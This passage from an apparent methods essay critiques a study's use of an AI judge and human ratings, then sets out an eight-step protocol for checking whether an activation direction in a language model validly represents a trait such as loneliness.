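Geng and colleagues used the same judge to select responses, and checked it against four human annotators on 100 of them. Of the responses the judge would keep, 79% showed the intended trait by human consensus, 15% were ambiguous, and 6% showed the opposite. Their dialogue test is less prone to circularity because it uses new text and human ratings. But the ratings come from the website they also used to pick the extreme characters for each trait, so misconceptions shared by its visitors could affect both the directions and the test.

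### A validation protocol

The following order puts the checks that take less work first and avoids interpreting later results from a measure that has already failed. The example is loneliness.

1. State whose loneliness the direction is supposed to represent, in which population, and what would count against the claim. Write down the expected correlations with other traits before looking at the data.
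2. Build the direction from one group of students and one set of materials. Choose the layer and other settings on that group, then leave them unchanged.
3. Measure reliability by rebuilding the direction from separate halves of the data and by rewording the prompts. If positions along it have a standard deviation of 4 between students and 2 between rewordings, the reliability is 16/(16 + 4), or 0.80. If both standard deviations are 1, it is only 0.50, even though the scores look more stable.
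4. Compare new students' positions with a measure of loneliness that isn't in the prompt. A second questionnaire is a start, but ratings by friends would be a more independent method. Report how well a regression on the raw answers does at the same task.
5. Add rival traits, such as low mood and neuroticism, and fill in the multitrait-multimethod matrix. With 272 students, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval of about 0.10 on either side, so it can be distinguished from 0.25 but not from 0.40. More elaborate statistical models of such matrices often run into estimation problems, according to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, so it makes sense to publish the plain correlations too.
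6. Use the direction to predict what the model writes in open tasks, for example whether the character turns down an invitation. People who don't know the students' scores should code the answers. If an AI judge does it, it shouldn't be the one that helped build the direction.
7. Change the student's value along the direction, as in the patching test, and check that the answers and the open-task behaviour shift as predicted while unrelated answers stay the same.
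8. Repeat the tests in unrelated model families and with people from another population, in their own language.

The published Taiwanese data would be enough for many of these steps, but not for the fourth and fifth, which need a second measure of loneliness.
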